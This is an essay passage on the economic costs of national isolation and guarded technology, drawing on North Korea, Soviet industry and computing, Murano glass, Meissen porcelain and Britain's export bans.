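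North Korea closed its border almost completely in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and its recorded foreign trade fell by about three-quarters that year. Output shrank by 4.5% in 2020 and fell again in 2021 and 2022, according to NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026). The fall in output was much smaller than in the 1990s, perhaps because the country had much less trade left to lose.

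North Korea's economy has since grown by more than 3% a year for three years, including 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The Bank of Korea credits cooperation with Russia, more trade with China and state building projects. North Korea has sent Russia munitions and about 15,000 combat troops in return for money, food and energy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. A Bank of Korea official said arms exports had stimulated manufacturing, according to NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*. The Bank's report said foreign currency earned by the troops and by workers abroad had also raised national income.

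Some of this growth is recovery from the pandemic, and making shells for a foreign army does little for North Korean living standards. Output has only now passed its level in 2017, when the United Nations tightened sanctions. Income per head in 2025 was 1.87 million won, about 3.6% of the South's 52.57 million. The Bank works from intelligence and trade data, and some specialists think its estimates are too high.

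If North and South Korea had the same income per head in 1970, the South's has grown about six percentage points a year faster over the 55 years since. Even if closure caused the whole difference, which is implausible, an isolated project that would otherwise grow 30 points a year faster than the world economy would still catch up, in about 30 years instead of 24. A project with a 3-point advantage would never catch up, because closure would leave it growing more slowly than the world economy.

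### Albania, Burma and Spain

Albania's communist leader, Enver Hoxha, broke with Yugoslavia in 1948, the Soviet Union in 1961 and China in 1978. The 1976 constitution banned foreign loans and foreign investment. After 1978 Albania had no patron and paid for its imports mainly with chromium ore, oil and electricity. It had grown quickly while Soviet and then Chinese engineers were building its factories, but output per head stagnated in the 1980s. Output per head also stagnated in much of the rest of communist Europe, which traded far more. Albania had been the poorest country in Europe before the Second World War, and it still was when the regime fell.

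General Ne Win seized power in Burma in 1962. His government took over foreign trade, banks and most large firms, drove out some 300,000 people of Indian origin and for a time gave foreign visitors only 24-hour visas. Rice exports, once the largest in the world, fell from more than 1.5 million tonnes a year to well under half a million by the early 1970s. Neighbouring Thailand was about twice as rich as Burma around 1960 and about six times as rich by 1990. But Burma also had several civil wars, and expelling a large part of its merchant class would have done great damage even if the country had stayed open to trade.

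Spain, which was neither communist nor especially poor, made self-sufficiency an official aim after Francisco Franco won the civil war in 1939. His government rationed foreign currency, licensed imports and restricted foreign ownership of firms. Other countries added to Spain's isolation after 1945 by shunning the regime, and Spain received no aid from the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild western Europe. Income per head did not return to its level before the civil war until the early 1950s. Italy, which had been a battlefield until 1945, recovered in about five years.

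By 1959 Spain had almost run out of foreign currency. In July the government devalued the peseta, removed many import controls and invited foreign investment. Over the next fourteen years or so, income per head grew by about 6% a year, as factories bought foreign machinery and millions of tourists arrived. Franco remained in power throughout, so neither the country nor its ruler can explain the change.

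Spain's reversal does not isolate the effect of trade, because the same reforms also brought down inflation. Growth had already improved in the 1950s, when the government loosened some controls and American aid began, and Greece and Portugal grew about as fast as Spain in the 1960s. The late 1940s are better evidence, because Spain stagnated while most of its neighbours recovered.

### Soviet growth from 1928 to 1970

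The Soviet Union is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that closed economies must grow slowly. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Robert Allen (2001) wrote that it was arguably the second most successful economy in the world between 1928 and 1970, after Japan. His comparison covered 56 countries and allowed for how poor each had been at the start.

| Period | Yearly growth of output | Yearly growth of capital | Yearly growth of productivity |
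|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 1950–60 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.2% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 1970–75 | 3.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.6% | 6.8% | −0.4% |
| 1980–85 | 2.0% | 6.3% | −0.5% |

In 1928 the Soviet Union had few machines and many underemployed peasants, so it could grow quickly by building factories and moving peasants into them. Allen simulated the economy to find which policies mattered. In his first simulation, 7% of new machinery and construction went back into the industries that made such goods, and firms hired only as many workers as was profitable. Industrial capital grew from 136 billion rubles in 1928 to 163 billion in 1939. When he raised the reinvested share to 23%, roughly the real figure in the mid-1930s, capital reached 259 billion in 1939.

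Allen then simulated state banks lending firms whatever they needed to meet their targets, which increased employment and raised the total to 318 billion. Adding Stalin's collective farms, which drove peasants into the towns with a terrible loss of life, raised it only to 344 billion, close to the real figure of 345 billion. Allen concluded that the country had not needed to export wheat and import machinery to grow fast, because it could use its own steel and machines to make more of them.

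Allen's critics doubt that this was much of an achievement. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) compares 1928–40 with tsarist Russia in 1885–1913 and finds that productivity generally stayed below its earlier trend. Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* adds an objection to Allen's method. His model fixes in advance how capital is divided between sectors and how freely people can move to the towns, while the critics' model derives both from people's choices.

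Tsarist Russia had been far more open. Industry grew by more than 8% a year between 1892 and 1903, while finance minister Sergei Witte borrowed heavily abroad. In 1912 only 55% by value of the machinery sold in Russia was Russian. Allen rejects the idea that this economy would have caught up with the West, but *Imperial Russia Was Doing Fine Without the Soviets* cites signs that it was at least keeping pace with western Europe before 1914.

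### How much the Soviet Union took from abroad

Allen's simulation tracks how much machinery the country made but not who designed it. Foreigners designed much of it. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) reports that foreign engineers designed several hundred Soviet industrial projects between 1928 and 1934. American firms' help was worth about 250 million dollars, or 1.2% of Soviet output in 1928. This small sum bought a lot because Soviet factories could use each design many times.

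The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979) that until 1941 most Soviet industries raised output by installing and expanding the Western plants acquired in a brief period around 1930. The designs came mostly from American companies such as Ford and General Electric, and nearly half the equipment came from Germany. A Soviet speech of 1934, *Russia's Economic Growth*, puts lathe imports during the First Five-Year Plan (1928–32) at 70,000. Domestically made lathes were only 38% of the total in those years, up from 22% before the First World War.

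From 1931 to 1933 the Soviet government recruited more than 5,000 ethnic Finns from the United States and Canada to work in Karelia, a forested region on the Finnish border. They brought saws, axes, tractors and trucks, and they trained local foremen. Markevich and Santavirta compared wood-processing enterprises that received this help with unassisted ones in Karelia and a neighbouring region. Output per worker had stagnated equally in both groups during the 1920s. Afterwards it rose about 60% more in the enterprises that had help, and the difference lasted until at least 1938, by which time many of the foreigners had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges.

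The gains were larger where local workers were better educated and where they spoke a language close to Finnish. This suggests that much of the benefit came from unwritten skills that people had to explain to one another. The two economists found no such gain for the region's economy as a whole, so the 60% figure doesn't measure what Western help did for Soviet industry in general.

The imports then fell, but the Soviet Union kept acquiring foreign technology. Soviet factories copied the Caterpillar tractor and sold it as the Stalinets, or "Stalinist". According to *Reassessing Cold War Europe*, copying and espionage were the main sources of such technology for most of Stalin's rule after the First Five-Year Plan, apart from American wartime supplies. After 1945 the Soviet Union carried off at least two-thirds of Germany's aircraft and electrical industries. Between 1959 and 1963 it bought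 at least 50 complete chemical plants.

By the 1970s only about 4 to 6% of Soviet equipment was Western. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute and the Wharton School estimated that, if purchases of Western equipment had stayed at their 1968 level, the economy would have grown by 29.6% over the next five years instead of 32.1%. Others used the same data and found no clear sign that Western machines were more productive than Soviet ones. Restrictions on contact with foreigners may have reduced the benefit. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* reported that factory managers often installed imported equipment badly because officials were reluctant to let them talk to the suppliers.

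The Soviet Union shows that a country can grow fast with little foreign trade, but not that it can do so without foreign ideas. Its share of world output also changed little between 1950 and 1973, because the rest of the world was growing quickly too. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that share at between 9 and 10% in both years.

Self-sufficiency became more expensive for the Soviet Union as its best mines ran out. Japan had almost no oil or iron ore, so it bought them wherever they were cheapest. The Soviet government insisted on producing nearly everything itself and moved mining and drilling to Siberia. Between 1975 and 1985, the Soviet coal industry's capital rose by 62% and its workforce by 25%, but its output rose by only 4%. Allen also blames wasteful refitting of old factories and the transfer of researchers to weapons work. He calculates that if the arms race caused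 the fall in productivity growth, it accounts for over half of the slowdown. Soviet output per head was about 50% higher than Japan's in 1950 but only 40% of Japan's by 1989, although both countries had invested a similar and rising share of their output.

### Separating closure from its usual companions

North Korea, Albania, Burma and the Soviet Union all had state-run economies, so simply comparing them with open neighbours does not separate the effects of closure from those of state planning. Periods when a country's trade changed but its economic system did not are more useful. North Korea's output collapsed after it lost Soviet support, though its economic system stayed the same. Albania's growth stalled after it lost China's help, but this is weaker evidence because communist Europe as a whole was stagnating.

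War distorts several of the records. North Korea has long spent a very large share of its output on its army, and Burma's government was fighting rebels throughout the period. The Soviet Union lost most of a decade of growth to the Second World War, so its record would probably look better without the war.

The United Nations began to impose sanctions on North Korea only in 2006, so they cannot explain why South Korea was so far ahead by 1990. Isolation imposed by outsiders may be better evidence about the effects of lost trade than isolation a country chooses for itself. But it is worse evidence about policy, because a government that wants to trade and can't may behave quite differently from one that wants to be left alone.

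Countries may also close themselves off because they are weak. Burma and Albania were poor to begin with, and their rulers feared foreign domination. Tokugawa Japan's rulers, by contrast, had recently unified the country and closed it from a position of strength. It then had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace, with private trade and busy markets. That makes it the best long record of closure's effects, although the comparison with Britain exaggerates the loss.

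Given these objections, the strongest evidence comes from Japan's record, North Korea's collapse in the 1990s and Spain's stagnation after 1945. These cases support the claim that closure is costly, but they don't yield a single estimate of its effect on growth. Burma's record is very weak evidence because too much else went wrong at the same time. South Korea's income per head is now about 28 times the North's, but nobody can say how much of that difference is due to closure.

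All of these countries were also behind the world's technological leaders when they closed, so they gave up the chance to copy what others had already worked out. Judging by the American figures in Keller's survey, a leader would lose less by closing because it would have less to copy.

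## Soviet computing after the decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union began close behind the world leaders in computing. In 1951 a team in Kiev under Sergei Lebedev completed MESM, the first computer in continental Europe that stored its own program. Britain had put its first such machine into service in 1949 and the United States in 1950, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979).

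Lebedev's institute in Moscow later designed the BESM-6, which carried out a million instructions a second. Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott (1989), in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*, judged that it came close to the world's best machines of its generation, though the American CDC 6600 of 1963–64 was much more powerful. Soviet factories made only about 200 between 1965 and 1977. Scientists still relied on them in the late 1980s because there were too few newer machines.

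The Soviet Union fell furthest behind in office computing. American firms had long sold cash registers, typewriters and punched-card machines, so they already had salesmen and business customers when computers arrived. Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific and engineering calculation. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor in about 15 years. By 1968 Soviet computer output was one twenty-second of American output, according to archival research in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026).

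### The case for copying System/360

IBM began delivering System/360 in 1965. It was a family of small and large computers that ran the same programs, so a railway could move from a small one to a larger one without rewriting its programs. Soviet users had to maintain their own machines and often modified them, so a program written for one computer might not run on another of the same model.

Soviet officials considered three options: concentrating on the country's own designs, buying foreign machines and copying them, or buying licences that came with documents, equipment and programs. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, the main maker of large computers, preferred licences as the cheapest and quickest option. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, says in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the government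 explored licences from Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens until the end of 1969 but did not provide the foreign currency in time. An American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market. The designers therefore worked from IBM's manuals, some of which were on sale in Soviet bookshops, and from material Soviet agents obtained secretly.

The strongest argument for IBM's design was the software already written for it. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for System/360. Programs are nonrival, so the Soviet Union could use all of them at little cost if its own machines followed IBM's instructions closely enough. Levin adds that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write a comparable operating system.

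Many Soviet designers objected. Lebedev's institute, which was supposed to lead the project, was sceptical of System/360's structure and of the idea of compatible machines. Others thought their own computers could still be improved a great deal, or doubted that IBM's programs would run on a Soviet copy. Some wanted to improve IBM's design, but every change would have made IBM's programs less likely to work.

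Boris Rameev, who had designed a compatible family of Soviet computers called Ural, later described sharp conflicts in 1969 over which foreign company to follow. Levin plays down these conflicts, but he had reason to, as a leader of the IBM project. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) concludes that the leadership ignored other options that leading scientists proposed.

There is little reason to think that Soviet designs would have kept up if the government had rejected copying IBM. They were behind before the copying began, since Ural machines of 1965 were comparable to IBM's models of 1960–61. Lebedev's institute went on to design its own large computers, the Elbrus series, but did not begin extended production until 1979 and never made enough of them to replace the BESM-6. Many Russian historians blame the decision to copy for ending original Soviet computing, but the government's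 decree of December 1967 did not call for that. It called for 24,300 computers by 1975, 40 new factories and the reconstruction of 56 old ones.

### Why the copies came late

The Soviet Union shared the work with five eastern European allies and called the new machines the ES series, from the Russian for "Unified System". In 1971 Soviet factories were supposed to make 20 of one early model but made five. That model cost 50% more than an older, faster Soviet computer. Chips arrived six to eight months late, and the factories delivered some computers without software, so their owners could not use them.

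The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the first ES machines went into service seven to eight years after the IBM models they copied. Indecision caused some of this delay. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official had leaked a plan to copy IBM around 1964, about five years before the official decision. But the second ES family, which copied IBM's System/370, also trailed the originals by seven to eight years, even though it needed no new debate about whether to copy IBM.

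Goodman found that the Soviet ES series took as long to develop as the IBM original. A follower that waits for a finished product and then takes seven years to copy it will stay seven years behind. To catch up, it must copy products faster than the leader develops new ones.

The copying was slow partly because Soviet engineers could see what IBM had built but often not how or why. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) gives two examples. IBM's microcode, the lowest level of its software, depended on the timing of IBM's circuits, so Soviet engineers had to write their own. For the ES-1050, a large model, they chose circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because Western articles had praised such boards. American engineers had since found that boards with many layers were too often faulty, and typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits.

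Small production runs also slowed progress. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Making millions of chips quickly shows engineers which steps ruin most of them, so a factory that makes far fewer improves more slowly, and its chips remain expensive and unreliable.

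Soviet factories also had little reason to listen to their customers. A computer plant's main target might be the number of central processors it made, and planners assigned it customers who could not go elsewhere. Goodman cites an ES-1020 at an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that spent three years in a room without air conditioning. It kept overheating, and the institute's computers worked three hours a day instead of the expected 15. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year.

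Even a modern factory was of limited use without good suppliers. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory that the company itself stopped making that year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than a twentieth of its capacity. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. Goodman and colleagues report that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had so much trouble getting materials and parts from other organisations that it began producing super-pure materials itself.

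Military secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, so they often repeated it. Few experienced programmers had clearance for classified projects, so some of those projects probably finished late.

Western governments added to these difficulties by restricting sales of advanced computers and of equipment for making them. Time magazine reported that Washington had blocked the sale of one $13 million computer. But an early CIA assessment suggests that the controls were only part of the problem. It predicted that the Soviet Union might make a computer suitable for economic data by 1975 if it could buy modern production equipment and advice, but that computer would still be a copy of one that American manufacturers had mastered in 1964.

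### The gap in years

The CIA compared the dates on which each country first delivered similar civilian products, using information available in November 1984.

| Product | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (large general-purpose computers) | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

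Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the lag of a country that makes a few good machines and many bad ones. The CIA added about four years to the Soviet gap in mainframes to account for quantity, quality and cost.

The size of the Soviet lag in memory chips depends heavily on what counts as production. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR*, an enthusiast's account, puts the Soviet manufacturer Angstrem only about a year behind Intel, with 4-kilobit chips in 1975 and 16-kilobit chips in 1978. The CIA had a report of adequate supplies of acceptable 16-kilobit chips in mid-1980, two years after Angstrem's first. By late 1984 American and Japanese companies were producing 256-kilobit chips, which the CIA did not expect Soviet factories to make until the late 1980s.

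In 1980 the CIA predicted that Soviet mainframes of the late 1980s would match Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a gap of about 15 years. Delivery dates up to 1984 did not show the gap widening in that way. But in a fast-moving industry, even a steady gap in years means a large gap in performance. If chip performance grows by 35% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, a follower five years behind has less than a quarter of the leader's performance.

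Five years is still a short gap for an isolated country. In Jones's growth model, a country that shut out all foreign chip designs would need about 70% of the world's chip researchers to be only five years behind. The Soviet Union had far fewer. Copying prevented it from taking the lead, but kept it much closer to the leaders than its own research could have.

### Isolation or central planning

Many of these failures seem to have come more from poor planning than from isolation. Freer trade would not have kept the computer in Uzbekistan cool, for example. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* argues that what matters most in the long run is a country's ability to absorb imported technology, spread it beyond one or two showcases and build on it. Soviet industry was poor at this. Even with IBM's operating systems and their documentation, it took about as long to adapt the systems as IBM had taken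 to write them.

Some Eastern European computer makers did better than the Soviet Union's, even though their economies were also planned. East Germany's ES-1040 could run an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. Goodman thought that some of these countries might be more capable than the Soviet Union for their size, and that one of the main reasons was their greater contact with the West. This is evidence that isolation mattered, though East Germany had also inherited part of Germany's advanced engineering industry.

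Isolation also meant that the weaknesses of Soviet computer manufacturers did more harm to the rest of the economy. Western Europe's computer makers fell behind IBM too, despite market economies and easy access to American ideas, but a French bank could buy an IBM computer. Most Soviet organisations had to use Soviet or eastern European machines, so they were as far behind as their suppliers.

Copying alone does not explain the Soviet lag, because the American company RCA and several Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture. Goodman considered the Japanese the most successful of IBM's imitators. The Japanese companies could buy parts abroad and had to win customers from IBM, so we can't tell from their success whether openness or competition mattered more.

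A shortage of money was another cause. The Soviet government cut the funds for carrying out the 1967 decree to little more than a third of the planned amount. Bodrova and colleagues think that the need to pay for new oil and gas fields influenced the choice of policy from the start. Goodman believed that the Soviet military could have had better computers in the early 1960s if it had pressed for them.

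Planning seems to explain better than isolation why Soviet organisations used their computers so badly. Isolation probably did more harm in chip-making, which needs equipment and materials from many specialist suppliers, most of them in countries that restricted such sales.

### Bombs, rockets and a one-megabit chip

With the same economy, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. By the late 1970s it had about as many nuclear warheads as the United States. Spies had supplied much of the design for the first bomb, but Soviet engineers did most of the later work themselves.

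The leadership gave these programmes the best people and materials, and the armed forces, unlike ordinary Soviet customers, could refuse poor products. The goals were also narrower. A bomb that worked in 1955 would still destroy a city in 1985, so a country that started four years late could catch up in the ways that mattered, whereas a computer chip would be worthless after thirty years. The historian Chris Miller adds in *Chip War* (2022) that copying could work for nuclear weapons because each side needed only tens of thousands of them, while chip makers had to learn to produce reliably in enormous numbers.

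Weapons designers could also work around bad parts at a price no ordinary customer would pay. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed during test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because the whole computer system did.

High priority helped less when a project needed a lot of computing. Goodman wrote that the Soviet space programme ran on "a computing shoestring", which was one reason the Americans overtook it. The CIA thought the lack of fast computers had also seriously held back work on missile defence.

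East Germany gave chips a similar priority. In September 1988 the Carl Zeiss company presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with samples of a one-megabit memory chip, developed partly with equipment smuggled from the West. American and Japanese engineers had made prototypes of such chips by 1984, and Toshiba was mass-producing them by 1986. East Germany made only tens of thousands before the communist state collapsed. In October 1989 its chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, warned the party leadership that the country's microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year.

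## Guarded techniques: silk, porcelain, Greek fire and Venetian glass

Unlike the Soviet Union, which spent decades copying other countries' techniques, China, Byzantium and Venice each had a technique that foreigners badly wanted and could not get for generations. These long monopolies are good cases for testing whether a country can outgrow its neighbours by withholding its own ideas.

### Silk and porcelain

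People in China were making silk by the third millennium BCE. By the first century CE a steady supply was reaching Rome, where Pliny the Elder thought it grew on leaves. Later stories tell of Chinese rulers who put silkworm smugglers to death, but distance probably protected the secret better than laws did. Korea, Japan and the central Asian kingdom of Khotan all had silkworms before Europe did. In about 552 two monks smuggled some to the emperor Justinian in Constantinople, and Byzantium began to produce its own silk.

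Nobody knows how much China earned from the monopoly. Pliny put Rome's yearly spending on goods from India, China and Arabia at 100 million sesterces, but this included spices and pearls, and traders along the route kept much of the price of silk. China had about as many people as the Roman Empire, most of them farmers, so silk exports can't have added much to its income. The smuggling didn't end those exports at once, since in 568 central Asian merchants still thought it worth sending an embassy to Constantinople to sell silk.

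Byzantium's emperors then made silk their own monopoly. In 1147 the Norman king of Sicily raided Greece and carried off some of its silk weavers. By the early fourteenth century Lucca, in Tuscany, was Europe's leading producer, until political turmoil in 1314 drove many of its artisans to Venice.

Chinese potters first made porcelain in the seventh or eighth century, by firing a white clay called kaolin with a ground rock at about 1,400°C. Europeans later bought it by the shipload, so they had pieces to study and knew that porcelain was possible, but they could not work out how to make it. In the early 1700s Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, was holding a young alchemist named Johann Friedrich Böttger captive, hoping he would make gold. Böttger instead joined the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus in testing different clays at very high temperatures. They succeeded in 1708,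 and the royal factory at Meissen began production in 1710.

In 1712 a French Jesuit in China, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, sent home a detailed account of how porcelain was made. He had learned much of it from Christian converts who worked in the potteries, which suggests that China had not been guarding the technique very closely.

Augustus guarded the porcelain process much more closely and kept it secret for about a decade. Claude du Paquier, an official at the imperial court, founded a rival factory in Vienna in 1718 and hired workers away from Meissen. For 25 years these two factories were Europe's only makers of true porcelain. Then workers who knew the process began selling it to other German princes. Porcelain brought Saxony money and prestige, but not power. Prussia occupied the country in 1756 and took over the Meissen factory.

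### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine crews sprayed at enemy ships through a nozzle. Callinicus, a refugee from Syria, brought the idea to Constantinople around 672, and the navy used it to help break an Arab siege a few years later. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to say that an angel had forbidden the empire to share it.

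Greek fire needed the right fuel, a way to heat and pump it, and a trained crew, and historians suspect that few people knew every part. In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 nozzles and a supply of the liquid, but apparently never managed to use them. Most scholars now think the fuel was petroleum mixed with resin, though nobody has recovered the recipe. There is no reliable report that the Byzantines used Greek fire in 1203–04, when Crusaders in Venetian ships attacked and took Constantinople. By then too few people may have known the method, or the empire may have lost access to the oil wells near the Black Sea.

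Greek fire earned no money because the Byzantine Empire never sold it. It probably saved the capital more than once, but it worked only at short range and in calm water, and Arab armies had their own petroleum weapons. Even with this weapon, the empire was much smaller in 1200 than before Callinicus arrived.

### Murano

Venice left much fuller records. In 1291 its government ordered the city's glass furnaces moved to the island of Murano, mainly to reduce the risk of fire. *Glass expert digs into secrets of historic Venetian process* (2016) reports that Venice could execute anyone who tried to smuggle the guild's secrets to competitors. The guild's own rules were milder. *The Culture and Technology of Glass in Renaissance Venice* (McCray, 1996) reports that from 1441 a glassmaker who worked abroad faced a fine of 100 lire and three months in prison.

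That fine was about two months' pay for a master who earned 100 ducats (620 lire) a year, as one did in 1460. Foreign rulers could easily offer more than the fine. In 1569 Bortolo di Alvise, who owned a furnace on Murano, asked Cosimo de' Medici for 200 ducats a year and a team of 11 workers, and moved to Florence. The guild also closed every furnace for part of the autumn, which made it easier for members to leave then.

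The most valuable secret was cristallo, a clear, nearly colourless glass that Murano's makers developed around 1450. An inventory of 1458 lists 17 pieces at 12 lire, over a hundred times as much per piece as ordinary tumblers, though their shapes may also have been more elaborate. Glass was a small business for Venice. According to a report that McCray cites, Murano's sales in 1592 came to about 182,000 ducats, while Venice's woollen cloth that year was worth about 2.2 million. If secrecy doubled the price of all this glass, it brought in 91,000 ducats, about 4% of the value of the cloth. Venice as a whole lost ground to the Dutch and the English in the following century.

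By then Venetian glassmakers were working in much of Europe. Two of them were at Amsterdam's first known glasshouse in 1597, and the Florentine priest Antonio Neri published a book of Venetian-style recipes in 1612. But not every technique had spread. McCray analysed glass from Amsterdam, much of it from a dump dating from 1592 to 1610, and found that the clear pieces matched Venice's cheaper kinds. None was cristallo, which had been invented some 150 years earlier. The emigrants may have lacked the right materials or skills, but cristallo decays easily, so some may have been lost.

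English makers overtook Murano by a different route. In the 1670s they developed a heavy, brilliant lead glass that did not need the costly plant ash Murano imported from Syria and Egypt. In 1674 the Venetian ambassador wrote that Murano's emigrants in London were out of work. In France the minister Colbert hired Murano workers in 1665 to make mirrors in the Venetian way. In 1688 a French inventor patented a method of casting large plates, which halved production time and replaced skilled glassblowers with unskilled labour. Murano did not adopt the method until the mid-nineteenth century.

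Murano's glass industry survived the loss of its lead over competitors. Francesca Trivellato, in a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), shows that the island turned to small mirrors and to beads, which European traders exchanged for furs in North America and for gold, ivory and enslaved people in West Africa. Murano's furnaces used about 572 tonnes of ash a year in 1592 and nearly 1,200 in the 1760s.

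### What guilds kept and what they spread

The historian Pamela Long argues in *Invention, secrecy, and theft* (2000) that these three words meant different things in a workshop, a technical treatise and a patent system. In a later book she described how Venice treated glassmaking knowledge as the property of the community, while individual makers competed with private recipe books. So a master who emigrated could be stealing from Venice even if his recipes came from his own family.

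Murano's glassmakers did not keep secrets from one another for long. Their furnaces stood along a single street, and Trivellato notes that most of the island's makers could produce cristallo within a few decades of its invention. Each maker could build on the others' discoveries, which a single secretive workshop could not have done.

Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that guilds existed mainly to train apprentices. Training preserved skills that nobody could write down, and travelling workers spread them from town to town, whether or not the guilds wanted this. Guilds also gave their members credit and support in hard times, so members had more to lose if they ran off with a secret. Other historians, notably Sheilagh Ogilvie, think that guilds did more to protect their members' privileges than to spread skill.

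Venice's glass trade was less open to foreign artisans than its silk trade, but glass kept expanding in the eighteenth century while silk collapsed in the 1770s. This is only weak evidence in favour of keeping a craft secret from outsiders, because most of the growth in glass came from beads, which depended heavily on the low wages of women outside the guild.

### Leakage, rediscovery and substitutes

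| Technique | How long the monopoly lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese silk | about 3,000 years before Europe had silkworms | Leakage |
| Chinese porcelain | about 1,000 years before Europe could make it | Independent rediscovery |
| Meissen porcelain | about 10 years | Leakage |
| Greek fire | about 500 years | Its owner stopped using it |
| Murano cristallo | over 100 years before Florence hired Murano's masters, and about 220 before lead glass | Leakage, then a better substitute |

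Of the cases in the table, Meissen guarded its technique most strictly but had the shortest monopoly. Vienna was close enough to hire Meissen's workers, whereas hardly any European had met a Chinese potter.

When a technique leaks, the original owner can still use it as well as before, but has to share the market. A ruler can delay this by watching or paying the people who know the secret. But guarding them doesn't stop strangers from experimenting, and the more strangers there are, the sooner one is likely to succeed. If a tenth of Europe's glassmakers lived on Murano, and every glassmaker in Europe was equally likely to make each big improvement, Murano would have only a 1% chance of making the next two.

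A better substitute does the most damage, because the old secret loses its value even if nobody ever learns it. London's customers no longer needed cristallo once they could buy lead glass. The owner can limit the damage by copying the newcomer, though it then becomes a follower. Murano did this in the early eighteenth century, when it began making crystal glass with potash, as the Bohemians did.

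### Why a secret needs customers

None of these countries practised autarky. Murano had to import its sand, wood, clay and ash. The 1592 report gives destinations for 142,000 ducats of its glass, 72% of which went to buyers outside Venice and its mainland territories. The island's roughly 7,000 people could have used very little of this glass themselves. Chinese silk and Meissen porcelain also earned money abroad. All three industries practised selective secrecy, guarding their techniques while selling their products to foreigners. Greek fire was valuable without being sold, but the Byzantine state that used it lived partly on taxes from Constantinople, one of the busiest ports in the world.

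Venice also gained from techniques that leaked from other places. It took in Lucca's silk workers, and its patent law of 1474 rewarded inventors who brought in new techniques. At least 200 of the 1,904 patents its Senate issued up to 1788 went to foreigners.

Selling the product helped imitators. Böttger could compare his results with Chinese porcelain, while the Byzantines' enemies saw Greek fire mostly during attacks on their ships.

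### Secrets that left no record

Historians know about these techniques because they leaked, because someone rediscovered them or because their effects were spectacular. If a workshop closed without ever revealing an unremarkable-looking method, no trace of it would have survived, so well-kept secrets were probably more common than the records suggest. *Glass expert digs into secrets of historic Venetian process* describes how the glassblower William Gudenrath had trouble finding written accounts of Murano's methods, even though many museums hold the glass.

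The gap matters less for the question of growth. If a town or country had used a secret method to become richer than all its neighbours combined, historians would almost certainly know of its wealth, even if no record of the method survived.

### Britain's bans on emigrants and machines

Britain tried to guard a large part of its industry while it led the world. A law of 1718 forbade artisans to go abroad, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Later laws covered equipment. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned of penalties for loading any machine, model or plan used in making cotton, steel or iron goods onto a ship bound for a foreign port. A captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools forfeited 100 pounds, according to another notice there.

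Foreign governments wanted to get round these laws so that they could make cheap cloth and cannon as good as Britain's, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by the European Route of Industrial Heritage (ERIH). John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had joined the 1745 rebellion against the king, settled in France and recruited English textile workers there. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States after memorizing the design of its machines. The spinning machinery he built was running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright had patented the original. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concluded from government records that the bans grew steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

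In 1824 a parliamentary committee considered Britain's bans on artisans emigrating and on exporting machinery, according to Hansard, the record of debates. Parliament let artisans leave that year but kept the export ban on many machines until 1843. For those 19 years, a British mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that he could not legally send there. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, written in the 1830s, that the law sacrificed machine makers to machine users.

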